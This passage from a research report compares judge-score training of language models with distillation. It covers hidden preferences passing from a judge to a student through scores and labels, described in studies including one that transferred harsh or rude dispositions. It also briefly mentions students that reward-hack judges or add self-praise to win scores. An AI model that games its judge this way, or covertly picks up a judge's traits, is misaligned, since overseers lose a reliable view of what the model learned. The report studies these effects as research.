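| Best student: yes or no, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Best student: log of the second model's probability, β = 1 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The log-ratio reward is log(0.60/0.10), or 1.79, for the warm notice, 0 for the polite one and −1.79 for the blunt one. The exponentials of these rewards are 6, 1 and 1/6, and multiplying the reference's probabilities by them gives exactly the second model's probabilities.

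With the yes-or-no reward, each accepted notice gains the same factor, about 2.72 when β is 1. The polite notice therefore stays three times as likely as the warm one, as it was in the reference, however weak the penalty is. The student learns the judge's standard that notices shouldn't be blunt, but not its preference for the warm notice, which the judge would write twice as often as the polite one.

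In the last row, the reward is the judge's log-probability for the notice. The student ends up between the two models, so it picks up some of the judge's way of writing even though it receives only one number per answer. The GRPO experiments described below used this kind of reward.

The formula describes the best student, but training may never produce it. Suppose the reference would write a particular unusual notice once in a billion attempts, and a yes-or-no judge accepts only that notice. With β at 0.04, the best student would write it about 99% of the time. But the student in training would need about a billion attempts to write it once, and the judge would reject every attempt until then. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group, so its results differ somewhat from the formula.

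A log-ratio reward can take the student past the teacher. Doubling the reward's weight makes the student exaggerate whatever distinguishes the teacher from the reference, which in the three-notice example would give the warm notice a probability of 0.92. Yang and colleagues tested this with specialist teachers that had been trained by other methods from the student's own starting model. When they gave the reward more weight than the penalty, a single student outperformed all of the specialists, which ordinary on-policy distillation didn't achieve.

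### What can the student learn from a score?

A judge easily passes on its preferences and standards through its scores, because the answers in a group nearly always differ in length, tone or caution. The students in CHERRL learned to praise themselves or add blessings when a judge rewarded them for it. Yue and Vance's students picked up an unintended standard from judges that were too strict about former capitals, and stopped answering questions about them even though they still knew the answers.

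Facts are harder to pass on. If the student doesn't know which day the water will be off, it can guess one of seven, and a judge that knows the day will soon confirm the right one. But suppose the notice must also give the four-digit code of the building's water valve. The code contains only 13.3 bits, far less than a run's verdicts can carry, yet a random guess is right on average once in 10,000 attempts. A yes-or-no judge gives the student no useful information until the student happens to write the correct code.

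With partial credit, the student can learn a code that it would almost never have guessed whole. If the judge scores the number of correct digits, most groups of eight will contain some codes that are better than others, and over many groups GRPO can reinforce the right digit in each position. A detailed score can therefore reveal much more of what the judge knows than a single verdict, even if neither states any of the answer.

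A verdict may be enough to improve the student's recall of facts it has already seen. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) trains models to answer short factual questions without reasoning first, and rewards right answers. It attributes the improvement mainly to better recall of knowledge stored in the model. Right answers that the student gave only occasionally before training become its usual answers.

A score can also teach a student to avoid a falsehood without teaching it the truth. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an answer earns 1 only if retrieved sources support everything in it. A student that names the wrong inventor learns that its answer is bad, but the reward doesn't contain the right name. The student may instead say that it doesn't know, and the KL penalty is meant to preserve the correct answers it could already give.

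Skills lie somewhere between preferences and facts. A student that occasionally checks its arithmetic can learn to do so every time. Once the habit is common, the student may combine it with others and solve problems that its starting model almost never solved, so the range of answers it can write changes during training. At each stage, the student must still write some answers that score better than the rest. The fairy-tale student with the smallest amount of ordinary training had so little to build on that the judge's scores didn't help.

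### Hidden preferences in comparison labels

So far, the judge's preferences have been visible in the text, where anyone can notice a blessing or a refusal. A judge might also pass on a preference through text that seems unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in distillation, which is called subliminal learning. A teacher with a favourite animal wrote lists of numbers, and a student that imitated the lists came to prefer the same animal.

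In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had the student write the numbers instead. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B with no assigned preference, wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge was another copy of the same model, told in its instructions that it loved cats, lions or pandas.

A program scored each list by taking the log-probability the judge gave it with the animal instruction and subtracting the log-probability with a neutral instruction, so the judge didn't choose between the lists in words. The list with the largest difference became the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer. The student then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

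The experiment had two controls. In the swapped condition, the researchers reversed the labels, which should push the student away from the animal. In the neutral condition, the program chose the pairs without any animal instruction. Each student then answered 50 versions of a question about its favourite animal, each with five animals to choose from.

The table shows how much the students' preference for the target animal changed, on the paper's scale based on the probabilities of the answer options. The last column gives results for students that imitated numbers written by a biased teacher, as in the earlier work.

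| Animal | Normal labels against control | Swapped labels against control | Normal against swapped | Imitating a biased teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | +6.52 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | +1.40 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | +4.64 |

For cats and lions, the labels moved the student in the expected direction, and swapping them reversed the effect. The student trained on normal labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the student trained on swapped labels in 82% of the questions about cats and 96% of those about lions. For pandas it was 52%, about what chance would give. The questions were rewordings of one another, so these results are weaker evidence than 50 separate experiments would be.

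When the student imitated the preferred lists, the differences between normal and swapped labels were much smaller, at 1.22 for cats, 2.26 for lions and 1.35 for pandas. A second round of training raised all three differences with imitation but lowered all three with DPO, although the paper's abstract says that the effect strengthens over repeated rounds.

Choosing the best and worst of five lists allows 20 possible outcomes, so the channel can carry up to 4.3 bits per comparison, rather than the one bit Magistrali and colleagues describe. They also subtracted the neutral score, which removed most of what the judge would normally respond to and left mainly the effect of the animal instruction. A developer who wanted useful feedback wouldn't subtract it.

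They also tried a judge that named the list it preferred. This is closer to ordinary practice, although they still told the judge to choose the list that best matched its "inner preferences", not the better answer. The judge saw the two lists in both orders, and a program averaged its probabilities for the lists' labels. With the animal instruction alone, the result was mostly the reverse of what a hidden preference would produce. The student trained on normal labels favoured the target more than the student trained on swapped labels did in 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. When the judge had the instruction and had also already acquired the preference through training, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%.

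### The same question in GRPO

These experiments used fixed pairs of answers. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a preference also passes to a student trained with GRPO, where the student keeps writing new answers and each one gets a score. The students were Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-1.7B. In the main experiments, the judge was the student's starting model, given a favourite animal by either an instruction or extra training on 400 examples.

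The student wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.14. If a list broke the rules, for example by naming one of the animals being tested, a program gave it the lowest score in its group. Training lasted 80 steps, with 32 prompts per step, eight lists per prompt and a KL penalty of weight 0.04.

To compute the reward, a program ran each list through the judge and added up the log-probabilities that the judge gave to the list's tokens. Nobody asked the judge a question, and it wrote no verdict. The student received only the total, but these are the same probabilities that a teacher supplies in on-policy distillation. As in the last row of the three-notice table, this reward pulls the student towards text that the judge would be likely to write.

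An ordinary judge is asked whether a notice is friendly, so what matters is the probability of its verdict, not the probability it assigns to the notice's text. The experiments therefore don't show that a preference for elephants would reach the student through a written yes or no, a rubric or a score out of ten. The closest evidence comes from the judge that chose between two lists, and its results were weak and inconsistent. Coarse verdicts would hide many slight preferences by giving both answers the same score. Expected scores might transmit more of them, especially since GRPO can magnify tiny differences, but neither study tested expected scores in GRPO.

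Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair had the same initial weights and prompts, but their judges favoured different animals, such as a sloth and a lemur. The pairing was necessary because GRPO changed both students' preferences for reasons unrelated to the animal. These shared changes varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the difference between the two students.

Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 designs. They excluded two designs before training because fewer than half of the student's initial lists followed the rules, and repeated each of the others with 8 to 28 pairs of students. They established transfer in 17 designs at a 5% false-discovery rate, a threshold meant to limit the expected share of false positives among the positive results to 5%. One more design just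 missed this threshold, and they count it as established under a looser one. All 18 effects were in the direction of the judge's preference, and six came from number lists.

In one of the 18, the student had written words such as "squishy" and "slithery", which hint at a slug. Leaving that design out didn't change the status of the others. A stricter correction, which allows for any dependence between the designs, left ten of the 18. The experiments detected no effect for the remaining designs, but this doesn't prove that there was none.

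The effect was small. Kim and Choi compared the probabilities that the students gave to the two animals' names in 40 sentences. In a typical successful design, the ratio of the two names' probabilities differed by about 7% between the two students. If one student were evenly split between a warbler and a slug, the other would choose the warbler about 51.7% of the time. When the researchers sampled actual answers in 12 designs, the choice of animal shifted with the judge in two of them. Both shifts were less than one percentage point, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

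A further experiment gives good evidence that the judge's preference caused the transfer. Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and split the reward into the average of the two scores and the part that differed. Training on the average alone removed the transfer in both designs they tested, although the students changed about as much overall and followed the format equally well. Replacing the eight scores in each group with fixed values that kept the same ranking made no detectable difference. The ranking was therefore enough, and the whole run needed at most about 39,000 bits from the judge.

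### Why some preferences get through

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail. In the first, which they call emission, the preference must affect how the judge scores the lists. This happened in 45 of the 46 designs. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and in number lists each animal shifted the judge towards larger or smaller numbers.

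Having the animal's name in the judge's instructions seems to matter more than the attitude towards it, so the judge may not be passing on a liking for the animal at this stage. Judges told that they hated an animal had largely the same number preferences as judges told that they loved it. In three of the six designs retrained with "hate" in place of "love", students still moved towards the animal that the judge had been told it hated.

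The next stage, absorption, depends on the student. Reinforcing a list of invented words may happen to make the student more or less likely to write "otter" in a sentence about favourite animals. For transfer to occur, the lists the judge prefers must tend to be the ones that make the student more likely to name the judge's animal. If the judge's preferences are unrelated to these effects, the effects cancel out. Stronger absorption generally went with more transfer, but the design with the strongest absorption showed no detectable transfer.

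Transfer then has to build up over the 80 steps. The student's lists change as it trains, and a judge whose scores pushed it towards the animal at the start can later push it away. In the last stage, the change affects behaviour by reaching words that the student would use in an answer. A design with a sloth and a lemur had about twice as much transfer as one with a warbler and a slug, but only the warbler and slug design changed the student's choices. In that design, the change reached "Warbler", the capitalised singular form that the student uses when it answers directly.

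### Judges from other models and worse traits

The developer of a small student would usually choose a different, larger judge. Kim and Choi therefore repeated the experiments with the Llama judge scoring the Qwen student and the Qwen judge scoring the Llama student. They detected no transfer in any of the 46 designs. For eight of the successful designs, they also trained students with two 8-billion-parameter judges, one from each family. None of the 16 combinations met the criterion.

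The other judges' preferences still affected their scores, and the students still changed during training. But these judges favoured different lists from the student's own model, so their scores rarely pushed the student towards the animal. Across all 46 designs, the average effect with a judge from the other family was 0.002 on the paper's scale (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005). With the student's own model as judge, it was 0.016. This is reasonable evidence that any effect from a judge in the other family is much smaller, at least for models of this size. The risk seems greatest when a student's own starting model acts as its judge.

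Kim and Choi also replaced the animals with undesirable dispositions. The judge was again the student's own model, now instructed that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive. The paired judge was instructed that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. They tested 12 designs, each with 40 pairs of students.

Transfer appeared at some point in seven designs and was established at the end of training in six. In four of these six, the student moved towards the judge's disposition, and in the other two it moved away. One student, trained on numbers with a judge that loved rudeness, ended up closer to "polite". The effect was clearest when a judge that loved harshness scored the Qwen student's invented words. That student became more likely to describe itself as harsh, although the choices implied by its probabilities changed by less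 than one percentage point.

Kim and Choi call this a safety risk in standard GRPO. Their evidence is limited because they measured how the students described themselves, not whether the students were ruder to users. Some of the change may also come from the word "harsh" in the judge's instructions, much as an animal's name had an effect whether the judge loved or hated it.

They suggest measuring emission and absorption before training, by having the judge score a sample of the student's text with instructions for a disposition and its opposite. In the tests with dispositions, the three designs with the weakest absorption showed no transfer, and the other nine at first moved in the predicted direction. But absorption did poorly as a pass-or-fail test on the animal designs. In 57% of cases it correctly predicted whether transfer would be established, while always predicting that it wouldn't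 be would have been correct in 61%.

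## When is training independent of a stronger model?

A student model that learns only from scores can still depend on a stronger model. Suppose a developer trains a small model to write notices to tenants, and no larger model writes notices for it to copy. A larger model may still have scored the student's notices, written the practice requests, or labelled the examples used to train a small judge. Any of these could be true even if the developer says that the student had no teacher.

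### Four claims that often get mixed up

"Independent" can mean that the student does not copy a stronger model's text, that no stronger model scores its answers, that no stronger model wrote the prompts, checklists or checking code, or that no stronger model was used to train the judge. A system can be independent in one of these senses but not the others. "Stronger" here means better at the task when training begins, which does not always mean larger.

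The table applies the claims only to the reinforcement learning stage of three systems from earlier sections: VERIF, which combines programs and a judge to score constraints; the continuous chain-of-thought reward, which comes from one word of a judge's output; and the fairy-tale experiment, *Once Upon a Time*.

| Claim | VERIF | Continuous chain-of-thought reward | *Once Upon a Time* |
|---|---|---|---|
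| The student copies no stronger model's text | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| No stronger model scores the student | Fails: QwQ-32B scores soft constraints | Fails: Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B | Fails: Llama 3.1 8B |
| No stronger model wrote the prompts, checklists or checking code | Fails: Llama 3.1 70B wrote constraints and Qwen2.5-72B wrote code | Fails for most school problems: GPT-4 wrote them | Holds: the researchers wrote the prompt and rubric |
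| No stronger model trained the judge | Fails for the small judge, which learned from QwQ-32B | Holds: judge used as released | Holds: judge used as released |

VERIF depends the most on stronger models. Peng and colleagues took instructions and responses from four existing collections, including Alpaca GPT4, which contains answers by GPT-4. The student never imitated these answers, but Llama derived constraints from them, so they influenced what the student practised. The checking code depends less on the model that wrote it, because the researchers read the short programs and found almost no errors.

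For the competition problems, Shen and colleagues used past exam questions and about 14,000 problems from a public collection. They chose the collection partly because a language model had already filtered it. A model can therefore influence the prompts by selecting them, even if it writes none.

*Once Upon a Time* comes closest to independence. Mayer Martins and colleagues wrote the judge's instructions and revised them until the scores agreed with their own view of the stories. The training uses a stronger model only for the judge's scores.

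The answers in the table can change if earlier training counts. Peng and colleagues also trained a second student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and raised its score on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, from 59.9 to 75.6. The student was not trained to imitate another model during this stage, but DeepSeek had already trained it on text from the much larger R1. Similarly, the company that made a judge "used as released" may have trained it with the help of a larger model. Anyone claiming independence therefore needs to state which stages of training the claim covers.

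### Training a judge without a teacher

The small VERIF judge was trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge needs a teacher. Its judge, TIR-Judge, can write and run Python code before giving a verdict. In one example, a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words. A judge without code wrongly counts 392 words and accepts the poem, while a judge with code finds only 321.

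Training started from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and used about 26,000 examples in which the better answer was known. A judgment earned a reward of 1 if the verdict and format were correct and any code ran without errors and was run at most three times. A correct verdict with a fault in the format or code earned 0.1, and a wrong verdict earned 0.

One version, TIR-Judge-Distill, first imitated about 10,000 correct judgments by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and then went through reinforcement learning. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, started with reinforcement learning and then wrote four judgments of each example. A program kept one judgment that was correct and had working code, preferring the one that ran code the fewest times. The original model imitated the kept judgments and went through reinforcement learning again, and the cycle repeated.

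The next table gives the judges' average accuracy on PPE Correctness, a set of tests in which one answer is known to be right. All of them could run code.

| Judge | Scoring one answer at a time (%) | Comparing two answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| 4B, taught by Gemini | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| 4B, no teacher | 69.8 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.7 | 65.7 |
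| 8B, taught by Gemini | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 8B, no teacher | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.1 | 78.0 |

The version without a teacher did better in 14 of 24 comparisons across six benchmarks, two model sizes and both ways of judging. Gemini's judgments were evidently unnecessary for this task. The version without a teacher also trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemini's judgments were harmful.

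TIR-Judge-Zero learns without copying a stronger model's text, and a program scores it by comparing its verdict with a known label. Its prompts are only partly independent of other models, because models including Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B wrote some of the answers it learned to judge. Programs and known solutions determined which of those answers were better.

A developer could use TIR-Judge-Zero to train a student and say that no stronger model had trained the judge. Xu and colleagues leave training a student for future work and use the judge only to choose among finished answers. Such training would test whether students hack TIR-Judge-Zero, as students in the Meta and Yale study hacked the judges that, like it, had not imitated a large model's reasoning.

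### Learning from accepted plans

*Governance Records as Supervision* (Salas, 2026) separates training material a model produces itself from material supplied by a stronger teacher. The task is to repair a block-stacking plan after something changes partway through. A program called VAL checks whether the new plan works, so no language model acts as a judge.

Qwen3-14B can write a plan immediately or reason at length first. Salas let it reason about 32 problems, with up to eight attempts at each, and the plan validator VAL accepted a plan for 24 of them. He then trained the same model to write those 24 plans without reasoning. Before training, the model solved one of 80 new problems without reasoning and 30 with it. After training, it solved 57 without reasoning, using about 1/86 as many tokens as the reasoning mode.

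Salas repeated the training with eight other random seeds, the starting values for its random choices. The results ranged from 45 to 70 problems solved, so the gain did not depend on one lucky run. All the runs used the same 24 plans and one kind of puzzle, so the result may not apply to other plans or puzzles.

This method is distillation in the narrow sense because the student imitates text, but that text comes from the same model, so no stronger model is involved. VERIF uses several stronger models but involves no distillation into the student. Avoiding distillation and being independent of a stronger model are therefore separate goals.

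For comparison, Salas trained a student, Phi-4, on plans from a stronger related model, Phi-4-reasoning. The student went from solving 2 problems to 51, while its teacher solved 30. Much of the student's lead came from following the required format, which it always did, while the teacher did so in 41 of 80 cases. Among correctly formatted plans, 73% of the teacher's worked, compared with 64% of the student's. Salas ran this experiment with only one seed and a different model family, so it can't show whether self-produced plans are better than a teacher's.

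A further experiment tested how much the choice of training plans mattered. VAL, Qwen and a rule that checked only the format each chose 24 plans from the same set of candidates. In a single seed, students trained on these plans solved 102, 69 and 55 of 160 problems, respectively. Over eight more seeds, VAL's choices were clearly better than Qwen's in two, clearly worse in one and not clearly different in five. VAL guarantees that every training plan works, but the experiment doesn't establish that this reliably produces a better student.

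### A written rule on outside help

BabyLM is a competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) introduced an "interaction" track in which an outside model could respond to the student. The outside model had to come from an approved list and could not reveal its weights, hidden states or output distribution (its probabilities for the next token). The student could encounter at most 100 million words, not counting repeats, and text from the outside model counted towards this limit.

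Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, made the rules for scores explicit. The separate track disappeared, partly because it had attracted few entries and none had beaten the best models trained without interaction. Its methods are now allowed in the main tracks, under these limits:

| What the outside model provides | Rule in the 100-million-word track |
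|---|---|
| Text, including corrections | Allowed, and counts towards the 100 million words |
| Numerical rewards | Allowed, up to 100 million |
| Its tokenizer, weights or hidden states | Not allowed |
| Its output distribution | Not allowed as outside help |

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. Entrants may use an outside model's output distribution only if all the words that model was trained on count towards the student's word limit, which rules out nearly every large model.

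BabyLM's 2026 rules state that "distillation is not allowed", but the word has a narrower meaning there than in earlier sections of this report. Entrants may train the student on the outside model's sentences, which this report counts as distillation. In one of BabyLM's own example systems, Llama 3.1 8B rewrites the student's text and the student learns from the corrected version.

The rules clearly don't treat a judge's score as distillation. *Once Upon a Time* used about a million scores, or 1% of the limit. But the limit counts rewards without restricting their precision, so a yes or no counts the same as a number with ten decimal places. The rule is a useful model for describing an experiment, but it has no bearing on a contract about what one company may take from another, because the organisers wanted to imitate how children learn from parents and other children.

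### The dispute over "distillation"

Researchers outside BabyLM also disagree about what to call distillation. Shen and colleagues call their method "reasoning distillation" because they see the reward as drawing out a large model's knowledge. They distinguish it from on-policy distillation, which gives a signal for every token. Mayer Martins and colleagues say their method differs from knowledge distillation because it doesn't use the judge's probability distributions.

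The disagreement is partly about wording, but a judge's verdict can also contain different information from its token probabilities, because a model can recognise a correct solution that it would be unlikely to write. Shen and colleagues compared their yes-or-no score with a reward based on how likely the judge would be to write the student's solution. With Gemma 3 12B as the judge, the yes-or-no score ranked the correct solution higher in 85.0% of pairs from the school mathematics set GSM8K, while the likelihood reward did so in 49.5%, about the same as guessing. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were closer, at 88.0% and 81.5%, and on competition problems the likelihood reward did slightly better.

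Companies have more at stake in the definition. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek and said their purposes included rubric-based grading, with Claude acting as a reward model.

Anthropic defined distillation as training a less capable model on a stronger one's outputs. A grade is an output, so the definition can include judging. Anthropic also mentioned generating tasks for reinforcement learning, which concerns who wrote the prompts. It did not say how many exchanges involved grading, or whether grading alone would have been a violation if the customer had used an honest account.

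Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) described such attacks as covert, industrial-scale campaigns to extract one model's capabilities and replicate them in another. This definition depends more on purpose and scale than on the type of output. A few thousand grades for tenants' notices would hardly qualify, but millions meant to reproduce Claude's reasoning might. Anthropic estimated from early evidence that new defences had cut data extraction by around 90% to 99%.

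### What the accusations and replies cover

Later accusations were mostly about text. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), treated illicit distillation as one of seven kinds of harm, alongside fraud and cyberattacks. Anthropic accused seven laboratories based in China, including Xiaomi and Zhipu, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, which did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live customer conversations to Claude and trained on its responses. If they did, this was distillation under any of the definitions above.

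The US government took a similar position that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies called distillation itself legitimate, but objected to its use at industrial scale to extract restricted capabilities.

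The advisory does little to settle whether training on a stronger model's scores counts as distillation. It lists "reinforcement learning" among the capabilities that Moonshot distilled, which could mean that American models graded answers, wrote practice tasks or helped to write training software. Its details also need some caution, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

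China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. A spokesperson called them groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a common and neutral way for models to learn from one another that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. This response defends distillation in general and doesn't distinguish copying text from buying scores. It is also a government's reply rather than the companies' account of what they did.

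Contracts matter more than definitions for most developers. Anthropic said the February campaigns violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, and it did not offer commercial access to Claude in China. The accused companies would therefore have broken its rules however they used the answers, so their case doesn't settle what a customer with permitted access may do with a score.

That customer needs to check whether the contract restricts training on outputs, developing a competing model, or both. If it restricts only training on outputs, the customer has to work out whether a verdict counts as an output. If it forbids using the service to develop competing models, using a judge could breach it even if the student never trains on the judge's text. The same questions apply to services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the answers can differ between a company's consumer and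 business terms. Public accusations and government advisories are no substitute for reading the contract.

### Is independence worth the effort?

One reason to want independence is that a student might otherwise never surpass its teacher. The evidence shows that a student can surpass its judge. VERIF's main student scored 84.5 on IFEval, while QwQ-32B, which judged its soft constraints, scored 82.8. But IFEval tests only hard constraints, and the reward for those came from programs, not the judge. On FollowBench, which includes soft constraints, the student scored lower than the judge, 68.6 to 73.5. The integration experiment described earlier is better evidence, because the student was already ahead of its judge and still improved.

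A student can surpass a stronger model without being trained independently of it. The Phi-4 student solved more problems than the teacher it had imitated, even if formatting explains much of the difference. Both 8-billion-parameter versions of TIR-Judge, including the one that had learned from Gemini, beat Gemini when scoring one answer at a time. Imitation can give a student a good start without limiting what it later learns from a program or known answers.

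A better reason to train without a stronger model is to avoid its faults, although the benefit depends on the kind of fault. The Norwegian experiments give good evidence that a student can learn from a judge that writes clumsily without copying its prose. A judge's standards are harder to avoid, because the student is trained to meet them. In some experiments, judges passed hidden preferences to students through their scores, but mainly when the judge was the model the student started from. Replacing an outside judge with a copy of the student could therefore increase this risk. A student that judges itself can also become more lenient as it trains.

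Legal freedom has the least evidence, since none of the public documents above clearly distinguishes scores from other outputs. A developer can avoid a provider's terms of service by running a downloadable judge such as QwQ-32B, but still has to comply with the model's licence. Knowing that the student copied no stronger model's text is not enough to assess legal risk. The developer would also need to know which models provided the scores, wrote the prompts and trained the judge, and under what terms.

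The last reason is control over the standard the student learns. People can write the rubric, as Mayer Martins and colleagues did, but what counts as "readable" in each story still depends on the judge. Code that checks the output gives more control, because a person can read it and it applies the same rule every time. Salas's experiments show that a more reliable standard doesn't always produce a more capable student, but with code the developer at least knows what the student was rewarded for.

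A developer also has less control if another company runs the judge. The American agencies advised AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. If a company did this to a customer that used its model as a judge, the student would learn from rewards based on altered verdicts. A developer who keeps a fixed copy of the judge avoids this risk and can repeat the same training later, even if the judge is stronger than the student.
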